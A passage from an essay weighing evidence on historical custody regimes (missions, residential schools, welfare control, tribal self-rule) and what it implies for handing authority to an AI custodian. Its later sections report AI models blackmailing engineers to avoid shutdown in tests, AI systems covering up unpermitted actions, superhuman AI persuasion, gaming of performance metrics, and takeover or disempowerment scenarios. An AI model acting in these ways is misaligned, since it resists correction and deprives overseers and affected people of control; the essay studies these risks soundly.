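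Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, doubt that the data can support a firm conclusion. Neighbouring places tend to be alike, so two unrelated features, such as distance from a mission and distance from a prosperous coast, can be correlated by chance. The missions are close together, and a simple formula using only latitude and longitude accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in municipalities' distance from a mission.

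When Conley and Kelly added that formula to one of Valencia Caicedo's main calculations, the link between missions and literacy became much less certain. If missions had no effect, a link that strong would have arisen by chance about 19 times in 100, up from about 2 in 100 without the formula. They also replaced distance from a mission with random patterns that changed across the map in a similar way, and more than half of these patterns passed the usual statistical test.

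The researchers examined thirty historical cases, including the missions, and only two were statistically significant at the usual level after the full correction. They stress that this does not disprove any single study, because the available data can be too limited to detect a real effect. They also did not test the Franciscan comparison. The mission result is best treated as plausible but unproven.

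The result also describes places, many of whose current residents descend from Europeans who arrived long after the Jesuits left. Valencia Caicedo found that the effect in Argentina's 1895 census was concentrated among Argentines, not recent immigrants, which suggests that families passed on some of what they had learned. But many Guaraní had left by 1895. Studies like this can also go wrong if the people who joined or left missions already differed from their neighbours. *When selection trumps persistence* examines this problem using an 1849 census of missions in South Africa.

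### Years of colonial rule on islands

Feyrer and Sacerdote (2009), in *Colonialism and Modern Income*, report a broader result in favour of outside rule. They estimate that, among islands, each extra century of European colonial rule went with an income per person about 40 per cent higher today. The sample contains 81 small tropical islands that Europeans colonised between 1492 and 1916, according to a teaching handout by Jakiela (2026), *Colonialism*.

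Europeans might have colonised the most promising islands first, which would make colonial rule look better than it was. To address this, Feyrer and Sacerdote used wind patterns, which made some islands easier for sailing ships to reach and so influenced when colonial rule began, but should hardly affect incomes now. This method works only if the wind had no other lasting effect on incomes, and islands that were easy to reach might have traded more and grown richer under any government.

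The larger difficulty is deciding whose welfare the study measures. On many Caribbean islands, disease, violence and forced labour killed nearly all the original inhabitants, and most people there today descend from enslaved Africans. An average income of $15,000 on such an island would not be evidence that colonial rule had been good for the people who lived there when the colonisers arrived.

Two of the findings in Feyrer and Sacerdote's 2006 working paper still support the welfare argument. An island's history of democratic institutions did not predict its income. Years of colonial rule after 1700 also contributed more to modern income than earlier years did, so the kind of rule seems to have mattered.

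Some islanders have also chosen to keep a tie to the old ruler. In 1995 nearly three-quarters of voters in Bermuda rejected independence from Britain. This vote is weaker support for the value premise than it may seem, because Bermudians already elected a government that ran most of their affairs, and they could vote on the link to Britain again.

### Residential schools in Canada

From the 1880s to the 1990s, Canada sent about 150,000 Indigenous children to residential schools, which the government funded and churches mostly ran. Officials wanted to separate the children from their families' languages and customs, and from 1920 the law let officials force children to attend. In 1907 Peter Bryce, the Indian department's chief medical officer, reported that about a quarter of the pupils who had attended fifteen western schools were dead, many of them from tuberculosis.

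Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission counted about 3,200 deaths of residential school pupils in its 2015 report, and a national register has since added hundreds of names. In the early 1940s, pupils died at nearly five times the rate of other Canadian children of the same age. About 38,000 former pupils claimed compensation for sexual or serious physical abuse, and the claims process paid out more than three billion Canadian dollars.

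These schools nevertheless seem to have raised some pupils' later earnings and education. Feir (2016), in *The long term effects of forcible assimilation policy*, tried to separate the schools' effect from that of a child's family and region. Attendance depended on national policy, which changed over time, and on the Catholic Church, which was stronger in some regions than in others. Feir used these differences to compare people who were more or less likely to have attended for reasons unrelated to their abilities.

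Feir found that, on average, the schools made pupils more like other Canadians. Pupils became more likely to finish school and have a job, and less likely to keep up their people's language and traditions. The most abusive schools seem to have produced the cultural loss without the economic gain, though Feir calls this evidence only suggestive.

Feir used surveys of adults from 1991 and later, which could not include pupils who had died. If a school caused the deaths of ten children in every hundred and raised the incomes of the other ninety by a tenth, the surveys would show only the higher incomes. Many of the children who stayed at home went to poorly funded schools under the same Indian department, so the comparison provides little evidence about what good schools run by First Nations could have achieved.

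In *The Intergenerational Effect of Forcible Assimilation Policy on Education* (Feir, 2015), children whose mothers had attended residential school did better on measures of health but worse at school. If education was the policy's main benefit, mothers apparently did not pass it on to their children.

American Indian boarding schools also had mixed effects. In *The long-term effects of American Indian boarding schools* (2018), the economist Matthew Gregg found that reservations that had sent a larger share of their pupils to distant boarding schools between 1911 and 1932 now have higher incomes and graduation rates, and more people who speak only English. In a passage quoted by the blog Marginal Revolution (2017), he warned against taking this as an endorsement of coercion, because unmeasured harm to the first pupils might outweigh the later gains.

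Ursula Running Bear, a health researcher, studied more than 700 former boarding-school pupils from the Northern Plains and found that they had poorer physical health as adults than people who had not attended. In an article shared by Giving Compass, she says she looked at particular experiences, such as starting at seven or younger and rarely seeing family. People from troubled homes may have been more likely to attend, so the schools may not have caused the whole difference.

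### Control over welfare payments in the Northern Territory

In 2007, Australia made a policy change that gave researchers an unusually clear case to study. That June, after an inquiry reported widespread sexual abuse of Aboriginal children in the Northern Territory, the Australian government took sweeping powers over 73 Aboriginal communities. The inquiry had urged the government to consult the communities, but the government instead sent in police and soldiers, banned alcohol, took compulsory leases over townships and suspended the protection of the Racial Discrimination Act.

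It also introduced *income management*, which forced people to spend at least half of their welfare payments on essentials such as food and housing. *Conditioning Social Welfare Payments* (Billings, 2011) reports that the law's stated aim was to promote responsible behaviour, particularly in the care and education of children. Income management applied to welfare recipients in the listed communities whether or not anyone thought they had neglected a child.

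Officials introduced income management in one group of communities after another, so Doyle, Schurer and Silburn, in *Unintended consequences of welfare reform*, could compare babies whose mothers were already under it with babies from places it had not yet reached. In a 2020 version of the study, Schurer and her co-authors estimated that the policy reduced average birthweight by 95 grams, about 3 per cent of a typical baby's weight, even though it should have helped pregnant women eat better and drink and smoke less. They also estimated that it raised the share of babies with a low birthweight by 3 percentage points.

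Deborah Cobb-Clark, Nathan Kettlewell, Schurer and Silburn used the same staggered start to study school attendance. They had daily records from government schools serving the 73 communities and 10 town camps (University of Sydney, 2017). Attendance fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points in the short run (Life Course Centre). It returned to its earlier level after about five months, then improved little (Menzies School of Health Research, *School attendance, birthweight fell during Northern Territory intervention rollout, study finds*).

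Doyle and her co-authors suggest that the new rules may have caused stress, disrupted how families shared money, or left people unsure how to get their own money. The government was making other changes in these communities at about the same time, so income management may not have caused all of the harm. A defender of custody can also argue that the launch was clumsy and that a competent custodian would have made sure every pregnant woman could buy food. A clumsy launch would explain the early harm, but not the absence of a clear benefit once the scheme was established.

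In 2010 the government replaced the scheme with a revised one that covered the whole territory. Rob Bray and colleagues evaluated it for the government in 2014. They found no substantial evidence that it had changed what people bought or improved their children's welfare, and some signs that it made people more dependent on the system. Some participants, especially volunteers, said it had helped them. The evaluation had no comparison group of similar people outside the scheme, so it could have missed a small effect.

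Other researchers had also found little change under the first scheme. Schurer (2018) lists one evaluation that found no effect on what people consumed and another that found a limited effect on gambling machines.

### Self-government on American reservations

The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 ended the division of reservations into private plots. It also let tribes adopt constitutions, form businesses and borrow from a federal fund. But the Secretary of the Interior had to approve each constitution, and many let him veto later decisions of the tribal council. About 180 tribes accepted the act. Others, such as the Navajo, rejected it but could still govern themselves in other ways, sometimes with less federal oversight.

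The economists Dustin Frye and Dominic Parker used reservations' votes on the act to study federal supervision. They found that incomes later grew more, on average, on reservations that had rejected it, but outcomes also varied more widely among them. This suggests that supervision may have prevented some failures as well as some successes.

The tribes voted on the act themselves, so those that rejected it may have been different from the start. Officials at first counted adults who did not vote as yes votes, which put some unwilling tribes under the act. Looking only at tribes with close votes reduces the first problem but leaves few to compare.

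In 1975 Congress let tribes take over federal programmes such as schools, clinics and forestry, and their funding. A tribe could later hand a programme back. Stephen Cornell and Joseph Kalt, who founded the Harvard Project on American Indian Economic Development in the 1980s, concluded that tribes that made their own decisions consistently did better than those that left decisions to federal officials.

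Matthew Krepps and Richard Caves found that tribes produced more timber and got better prices for it when they moved forestry jobs from the Bureau of Indian Affairs to their own staff. A tribe's income depended on the price of timber, unlike a Bureau forester's salary.

The Harvard Project also found that real income per person rose by 21 per cent in the 1990s on reservations without casinos and by 36 per cent on those with them, compared with 11 per cent for the United States as a whole. Income on reservations was still less than half the national average. It had fallen in the 1980s, however, when self-government was already spreading and the federal government was cutting its spending. Nobody can say how much of the later growth came from self-government without a comparison group of similar reservations that stayed under federal management.

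Cornell and Kalt do not think self-rule is enough by itself. They compared the White Mountain Apache of Arizona, who ran several successful businesses, with the Oglala Sioux of Pine Ridge, who were much poorer. Both tribes had the kind of constitution that federal officials promoted after 1934, which concentrated power in a central government. Cornell and Kalt argue that this suited the Apache tradition of strong single leaders but clashed with the Sioux tradition of dividing power among local groups. A comparison of two tribes cannot prove the point, but it suggests that even a constitution meant to give people more control may fail if outsiders design it.

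Not all the evidence favors self-government. In 1953 Congress gave several states jurisdiction over reservations without requiring the tribes' consent. Terry Anderson and Dominic Parker found in 2008 that incomes had grown faster on reservations under state courts than on those under tribal courts. They think that lenders and investors trusted the state courts more to enforce contracts. If they are right, outside authority over one limited matter can raise people's incomes even without their consent.

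### Local control and youth suicide in British Columbia

In 1998 the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde published a study of suicide among young First Nations people in British Columbia. The overall rate was very high, but more than half of the province's nearly 200 bands had no youth suicides between 1987 and 1992. About a tenth of the bands accounted for 90 per cent of the deaths.

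Chandler and Lalonde checked whether each band had six things: some self-government, a long-standing claim to its traditional land, buildings for cultural activities, and some control over its schools, its health services, and its police and fire services. In bands with none of the six, about 137 in every 100,000 young people died by suicide each year, while no young people did in bands with all six. Lalonde and Chandler later found a similar pattern in data for 1993 to 2000.

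They believed these markers showed how well a community had kept its culture alive. The psychiatrist Laurence Kirmayer and others have objected that most of the markers measure local control instead. That criticism makes the study more relevant to custody, because a custodian takes away control over schools and clinics.

Small numbers are a more serious problem. A band with 100 young people and the highest of these suicide rates would have about an even chance of recording no suicides in five years. Chandler and Lalonde reduced this problem by pooling bands, but few bands had all six markers. Causation may also run the other way, because a community in crisis is less able to negotiate control of a clinic. The pattern is striking enough to take seriously, but it does not show that giving a particular band control of its police would save a particular number of lives.

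### The results together

| Study | What the researchers compared | Main result | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valencia Caicedo | Municipalities nearer to and farther from old Jesuit missions | Schooling 10–15% higher and incomes 10% higher near missions | Hard to separate from other regional differences |
| Feyrer and Sacerdote | Islands with longer and shorter colonial rule | Income about 40% higher per extra century | Many original inhabitants left no descendants to count |
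| Feir | Indigenous adults more and less likely to have attended residential school | Economic gains and cultural loss; apparently only loss at the most abusive schools | Omits pupils who died |
| Gregg | Reservations that sent more and fewer pupils to boarding school | Higher income and graduation rates; more people who speak only English | Leaves out costs to the first pupils |
| Doyle and colleagues | Births with and without income management | Babies 95 grams lighter | Other policies changed at about the same time |
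| Cobb-Clark and co-authors | School attendance before and after income management | Down 2.7 points, then back to its earlier level | Other policies changed at about the same time |
| Bray and colleagues | Spending and family welfare under the later scheme | No clear improvement | No untouched comparison group |
| Frye and Parker | Reservations that accepted and rejected the 1934 act | Higher average income growth where tribes rejected it | Tribes chose for themselves |
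| Harvard Project | Reservation incomes and national incomes in the 1990s | Up 21% without casinos, against 11% nationally | No similar reservations without self-government |
| Chandler and Lalonde | Bands with more and less local control | Youth suicide rate of about 137 per 100,000 with no markers, zero with all six | Few deaths; healthier bands may gain control more easily |

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they compare custody with. A Guaraní family outside the Jesuit missions might have lived under the Franciscans or worked for a Spanish settler. A Canadian child who avoided residential school usually remained a ward of the same department. The mission and residential school studies therefore mostly compare one form of custody with another, or with neglect. The American forestry study comes much closer to comparing custody with self-rule, because it compares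 federal and tribal staff managing the same trees. A custodian who builds schools can do more good than one who doesn't, even though the wards might run those schools better themselves.

The results also depend on what researchers measure. Feir and Gregg both recorded the loss of a language, but economists have no agreed way to subtract it from a rise in income. Suppose a woman earns more because she went to a residential school, but she lost her language there and cannot talk to her grandmother. Her higher wages appear in the results as a gain, but the conversations she missed have no dollar value. She might think the exchange was worth it, but nobody gave her or her parents the choice. Income is also an incomplete measure of self-government, since some people may value a tribal council even if it makes them no richer.

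### What the numbers do to the value premise

The studies give some support to the premise that wards gain much more than they lose. People can grow richer under rulers they did not choose, and good teaching may benefit a region long after the teachers have left. A handoverist could reasonably add that most past custodians taught badly or hardly at all, so their results understate what a better custodian could achieve.

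But the gains seem to come from services that do not require a custodian. If the mission result is real, the contrast with the Franciscans suggests that schools and crafts made the difference. The Jesuits could have taught reading without deciding where people lived or whom they could marry. A custodian's services count in favour of custody only if the wards could not have got them any other way. For the Guaraní in the 1630s, protection from slavers may have been such a service, although they did much of the fighting themselves.

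Recent changes in control also seem to show that wards lose some ordinary welfare, such as health and income, as well as dignity or a feeling of independence. When the Australian government took control of people's spending, their children did not measurably benefit, and babies may have been born smaller. Tribes that took control of their forests earned more from them. Anyone making the welfare argument for custody has to subtract such losses from the gains. The size of the losses is uncertain, because the best-measured case covers only welfare payments and the most dramatic result, on youth suicide, is among the hardest to interpret.

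The American law of 1975 shows one way to end custody while keeping the custodian's services. A tribe can run its own clinic with federal money, hire the same doctors, and return it to federal management if the clinic does badly. Its members don't have to give up good medical care to have a say in how they receive it.

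## How far the historical record applies to an AI custodian

Danish doctors, Queensland's protectors and Oklahoma's guardians had careers to protect and limited time, and they shared their neighbours' prejudices. An AI might have none of these weaknesses, so a handoverist can accept the record of past custodians and still object that it describes the wrong kind of ruler. But some of the harm came from the position these people held rather than from their characters, and an AI in the same position might repeat it or do worse.

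### Whether the record is fair to custodians

Custody that goes badly produces inquiries, lawsuits and newspaper stories, while an honest nephew who pays his aunt's bills until she dies leaves only a few forms in a courthouse. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 guardians are abusive, half of those end up in an inquiry or a trial, and one in a hundred of the good ones leaves a record that anyone reads. A historian would find 25 abusive guardians and about ten good ones, and might conclude that more than 70 per cent were abusive when the true figure was 5 per cent.

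Defenders of custody can fairly object that we can't estimate from the historical record how often custody goes wrong. American auditors chose their 20 cases of guardian abuse for their severity, and the Greenland inquiry heard mainly from women with a grievance.

Other biases in the record make custodians look better than they were. Custodians wrote most of the documents and lost or destroyed many of them, including Brazil's Figueiredo report, which was missing for more than forty years. Later surveys of pupils from Canada's residential schools could not include those who had died there. Delays in correcting errors also look shorter than they were, because historians can measure them only for errors that somebody eventually corrected.

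Estimating how common abuse is requires a fair sample, but a few well-documented cases are enough to show that sincere officials can badly misjudge their wards. Some of the evidence is also unrelated to scandals about custodians. For example, economists could study tribal forestry because federal and tribal staff had managed the same trees.

A bigger gap is that no past custodian was far more intelligent than every one of its wards. Parents and court guardians come closest, and both answer to judges. The record therefore contains no direct test of a custodial AI. We can only use it to work out which causes of failure would still be present under one.

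### Knowledge, and agreement that an AI could produce

Many past mistakes came from distance or inattention. An AI that could speak to every ward in her own language and remember what she said would avoid many of them.

An AI custodian could still make the kind of mistake A. O. Neville made, which better information would not have corrected. If its makers or its training gave it a mistaken idea of a good life, it would pursue the wrong aim even with excellent data.

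Consent normally helps to expose such mistakes, because a ward who can refuse gives her custodian evidence about what she wants. But her agreement is good evidence only if the custodian holds back from persuading her. Suppose half the women in a town want a contraceptive coil, and 95 per cent of them accept when a doctor offers one. If only 10 per cent of the other women accept, about nine in ten of those who say yes want a coil. If the doctor persuades 90 per cent of the others to accept, the figure falls to about half, and he learns almost nothing from asking.

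AI systems are already better than skilled people at persuading others by text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked participants to rate their agreement with a position on British policy, argue about it by text with an AI or a person, and then rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

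In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. Winning an argument with its wards would therefore give a custodian little reason to think it was right.

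These effects mostly faded. Among participants Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants were paid volunteers who gave a stranger their attention for a quarter of an hour, and the experiments do not show that an AI could keep a whole people contented for decades. But some decisions need people's agreement only at the moment of decision, as when the commissioners collected Kiowa and Comanche signatures. An AI could also repeat its conversations any number of times.

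A custodian that wanted to learn from its wards could ask for their views before giving its own, keep its messages short, and let them consult an adviser it did not control. An AI could do this more patiently than a colonial official. But its wards would have no way to insist on these practices, so this defence of the knowledge premise relies on the goodwill premise.

### Goodwill that has to last

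An AI need not share the greed of Oklahoma's guardians, and it would not grow old and leave its work to worse successors, as Rondon did. But Queensland's department put its own budget before its wards, even though the officials who defended its control of the wards' savings did not keep the interest for themselves. An AI could develop a similar fault if its makers rewarded it for something that only resembled the wards' welfare, such as low spending or few complaints. That fault might be present in every copy of the AI, whereas Brazil's Indian Protection Service had honest agents as well as corrupt ones, and some of their successors later changed the policy on contact from within.

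Much then depends on whether good behaviour that developers teach in one setting carries over to another. A custodial AI would hold powers it had never held in testing. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reported some success with this problem in *Teaching Claude Why*. In earlier tests, AI models from several companies had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Training Claude models on similar dilemmas improved their scores on that kind of test but not on separate audits.

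The researchers got better results by training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. The model's misbehaviour in the fictional tests fell to about zero, even though the advice concerned situations very different from those in the tests. The researchers suspect that this worked because it taught the model ethical reasoning as well as the right answers. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped.

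Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less encouraging about alignment training in general. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

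These findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over in experiments on older models, while Lindsey described how such training often turns out. They suggest that developers can sometimes teach goodwill that extends to situations not covered in training, but cannot yet count on it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* likewise warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the ideals it sets out. This uncertainty may be tolerable in an assistant whose maker can retrain it. A handover would need much stronger evidence, because people could not retrain a custodian that refused.

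Some insiders already think well of AI models' values. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, compares the values that Claude 3 Opus and a typical person would each reach after careful reflection. The writer thinks it would be close but would probably choose Claude's. The writer is still very worried about the alignment of future systems.

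Researchers may eventually be able to check an AI's motives more directly than anyone could check an Indian agent's. Lindsey's team studies the activity inside a model as it works, and now considers this research urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what a model writes may catch fewer problems. If such methods became reliable, wards could have evidence of goodwill that no past wards had. They would still need an independent inspector and some power to act on the findings.

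### Rulers who no longer need the ruled

Most past custodians needed something from their wards. A couple of Jesuits could not run a mission town without Guaraní chiefs, and Queensland's cattle stations needed Aboriginal workers. Both this dependence and goodwill therefore restrained the custodians.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that modern states also treat people well partly because they need them. A government needs workers to tax, so it has a reason to educate them. It also needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Governments funded by oil depend less on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. If AI supplied the labour, the revenue and the police, a government could lose most of its reasons to listen to its citizens, even if elections continued.

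On this account, people could lose power while becoming richer and safer, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people would struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI systems could outbid them for land and energy. Companies and governments could bring about either outcome by continuing to replace people with machines that did the work better, even if no AI plotted against anyone.

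The historical record gives this argument some support. The United States wanted the Kiowa's land more than their labour, and it gained when they lost their reservation. But a ruler who needs people may still treat them badly. Queensland wanted its wards' labour, and it took their wages. People who are needed have something they can withhold, but their ruler also has a reason to stop them from leaving.

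*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did essential work, they would keep some bargaining power. The argument also matters less if the AI is benevolent, because it would then look after people who were of no use to it, although they would have only its benevolence to rely on.

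Competition could provide another safeguard. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers an AI with no goodwill that wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, and no government is strong enough to punish theft. Rival AIs control other areas, and people can move some of their production there.

The AI can take everything this year, in which case people leave, or take less each year and keep them. Suppose taking everything brings it 100 units of zinc now and 10 a year afterwards, while moderate taking brings 40 every year. Taking everything then brings 60 more units this year but 30 fewer in every later year. In Thompson's model, the AI chooses moderation if it values next year's zinc at two-thirds or more of this year's. An AI that expected to last for centuries might well be that patient.

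This safeguard fails if people cannot move, if the AIs collude, or if one becomes much stronger than the rest. Thompson thinks that even a single dominant AI would probably tax people rather than ruin them, because it would want them to keep producing. He allows that it might enslave them, and give them food, medical care and education only as far as this increased their output.

Both results depend on people producing something the AI wants. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that machines could replace people almost everywhere, the AI might lose nothing if people left. Thompson replies that even an AI that was better at mining zinc might leave the job to people and use its time for something more valuable. That argument holds only if what people produce is worth more to the AI than the land and energy they use.

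People who leave a custodian put pressure on it only if it loses something when they go, and under Canada's enfranchisement law the custodian lost nothing. A system of rival AIs could create that pressure by making each AI's computing power depend on how many people chose it, but someone outside the system would have to enforce the rule. People who could always leave for a rival would also not be wards in the full sense, because no single AI would have final authority over them.

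### Checks that fail together

An AI could check its accounts with little effort, and might admit a mistake without fearing for its career. AI systems can already find ways to reduce some faults in other AI systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The best methods also worked on larger models and on tests the agents had not trained against. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

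Chen and colleagues chose the ten faults partly because each has public tests that measure success. They cite a warning that automated researchers could be dangerous where flawed human judgement fails to catch their errors. Past custody included both measurable errors and errors of judgement. An auditor could check whether Queensland had paid interest on a worker's savings, but no audit could have shown Neville that his aim was wrong.

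Even when inspectors found errors, the custodian could ignore them, and an AI with final authority could do the same. A large gap in ability might make this problem worse. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) divides accountability into three parts: people can see what a ruler is doing, make it explain itself, and punish it for doing badly. One check can compensate for another. For example, a central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor and replace her.

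If the ruler is an AI far more capable than its overseers, they may be unable to follow its reasoning, judge its explanations or tell whether a punishment would work. All three checks depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate the ruler for themselves, so Rost expects the checks to weaken together. The AI might also understand the measures of its performance well enough to shape them. For example, a minister who judged it by hospital waiting times might not notice that it had changed who counted as waiting.

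In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program that predicts reoffending, although its maker would not reveal how it worked. Disclosure would largely solve that problem, because people could understand the program. Rost is more concerned about reasoning that people could not follow even if all of it were disclosed.

This argument comes from political theory rather than experiment, and it may exaggerate how much overseers need to understand. A patient who cannot follow an operation can still find out how many of the surgeon's patients died. The argument is more convincing for a plan whose results would not appear for sixty years.

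Human supervisors can fail together too. Most members of the Permanent Mandates Commission shared the rulers' prejudice about Samoans, so the Commission corrected little. Rost considers only one AI but notes that several with different aims might check one another. They would do so better if they did not share training and mistakes.

The argument is stronger against custodial AI than against the arrangement Rost examines. The AI in that arrangement has a limited task, at least tries to perform it, and needs periodic human approval to continue. A custodial AI would have none of these legal limits.

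### An illustrative calculation

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows why the harm from slow correction can outweigh the benefit of good judgement. In the model, a society starts with 100 sound policies. Each year, every sound policy has a chance *e* of going wrong, perhaps because circumstances change, and every wrong policy has a chance *r* of being corrected.

Let *w* be the share of policies that are wrong. It stops changing when new errors balance corrections:

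*e*(1 − *w*) = *rw*, so *w* = *e*/(*e* + *r*)

A people that rules itself makes many mistakes (*e* = 0.2) but reverses them quickly (*r* = 0.3). In the long run, 0.2/0.5, or 40 per cent, of its policies are wrong. A custodian makes a tenth as many mistakes (*e* = 0.02), but nobody can force it to reverse them, so it rarely does (*r* = 0.01), and 0.02/0.03, or 67 per cent, of its policies end up wrong. If the same custodian reversed its mistakes much faster (*r* = 0.2), the share would be 9 per cent.

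| Years from the start | Self-rule | Custodian that corrects slowly | Custodian that corrects quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 18% | 8% |
| 30 | 40% | 40% | 9% |
| 50 | 40% | 52% | 9% |
| 100 | 40% | 63% | 9% |
| Long run | 40% | 67% | 9% |

The slow custodian looks better than self-rule for about 30 years. If we add up the years people spend under wrong policies, its total stays lower for about 70 years. An adult could therefore sensibly prefer the custodian for her own lifetime, but that choice could leave her grandchildren worse off.

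A good track record over ten years mostly shows that a custodian seldom makes mistakes. Both custodians make about 18 or 19 mistakes in that time, but the one that corrects mistakes quickly fixes about 11 of them and the slow one about one. People deciding whether to trust an AI should therefore examine what happens to its mistakes, including those it does not readily admit. They could give it policies they know are bad and see how long it takes to change them.

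Such a trial would have the same weakness as any test under supervision, because the AI's rate of correction may fall once people can no longer switch it off. This affects both Adelstein's condition that an AI first do well with smaller stakes and any use of Raz's service conception that relies on an authority's past performance.

Handoverists can take some encouragement from the model too. In the long run, only the ratio of *e* to *r* matters, so the slow custodian would match self-rule if it corrected just 3 per cent of its errors each year instead of 1. A custodian that made very few mistakes could do well even if it corrected them slowly. But if it never corrected any, every policy would eventually be wrong, however rare its mistakes were.

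The slow custodian's good early record depends on the assumption that every policy is sound at the start. If it took over from the self-ruling society and left the existing policies alone, it would begin with 40 per cent of them wrong and do worse than self-rule from the first year. To do well early on, it would have to fix nearly all the wrong policies as soon as it took over.

The model also treats all errors as equal, though a policy of taking children from their parents does far more harm than a bad bus timetable. It keeps both chances constant, while a real AI might improve with experience and its wards might become worse at noticing mistakes. It leaves out irreversible disasters, which are central to the case for handover. If self-rule carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year, the chance over 30 years would be about 26 per cent, and quick correction of other errors would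 not reduce it. A custodian could also make an irreversible mistake. Finally, the model assumes that everyone agrees which policies are wrong and gives no weight to who decides.

### What wards would gain and lose

An AI could offer more than any past custodian did. The Jesuits could teach reading but could not stop smallpox, while an AI might cure diseases that no human institution could. It could also spare its wards much of what earlier wards lost, since it would not need to ban a language, separate families or insult people to run a good hospital. For both reasons, the value premise is more plausible for a well-behaved AI than for the regimes in the record.

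People might use an AI's medical discoveries without giving it final authority, much as American tribes run their own clinics with federal money. Anyone who favors handing over final authority would have to show that the most valuable benefits require an AI that nobody can overrule. Preventing a war between states that refuse to cooperate more plausibly requires such an AI than curing cancer does.

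Even a perfect AI would dominate its wards in Pettit's sense, and the wards might lose interest in public life, as Mill expected. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a milder version, in which human culture flourishes but has little influence on the world. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which now produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than before but remain marginal within the states around them.

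An AI that governed everyone could also make the loss of self-rule harder to notice. The Marshallese could compare American rule with Japanese rule, and colonised peoples could see independent countries and ask for the same. Children born under a worldwide custodial AI would have no self-governing society to observe, and might learn about self-rule mainly from the AI. If they said they were content, that would be weaker evidence than Bermuda's vote to stay with Britain, because Bermudians knew of other islands that had left.
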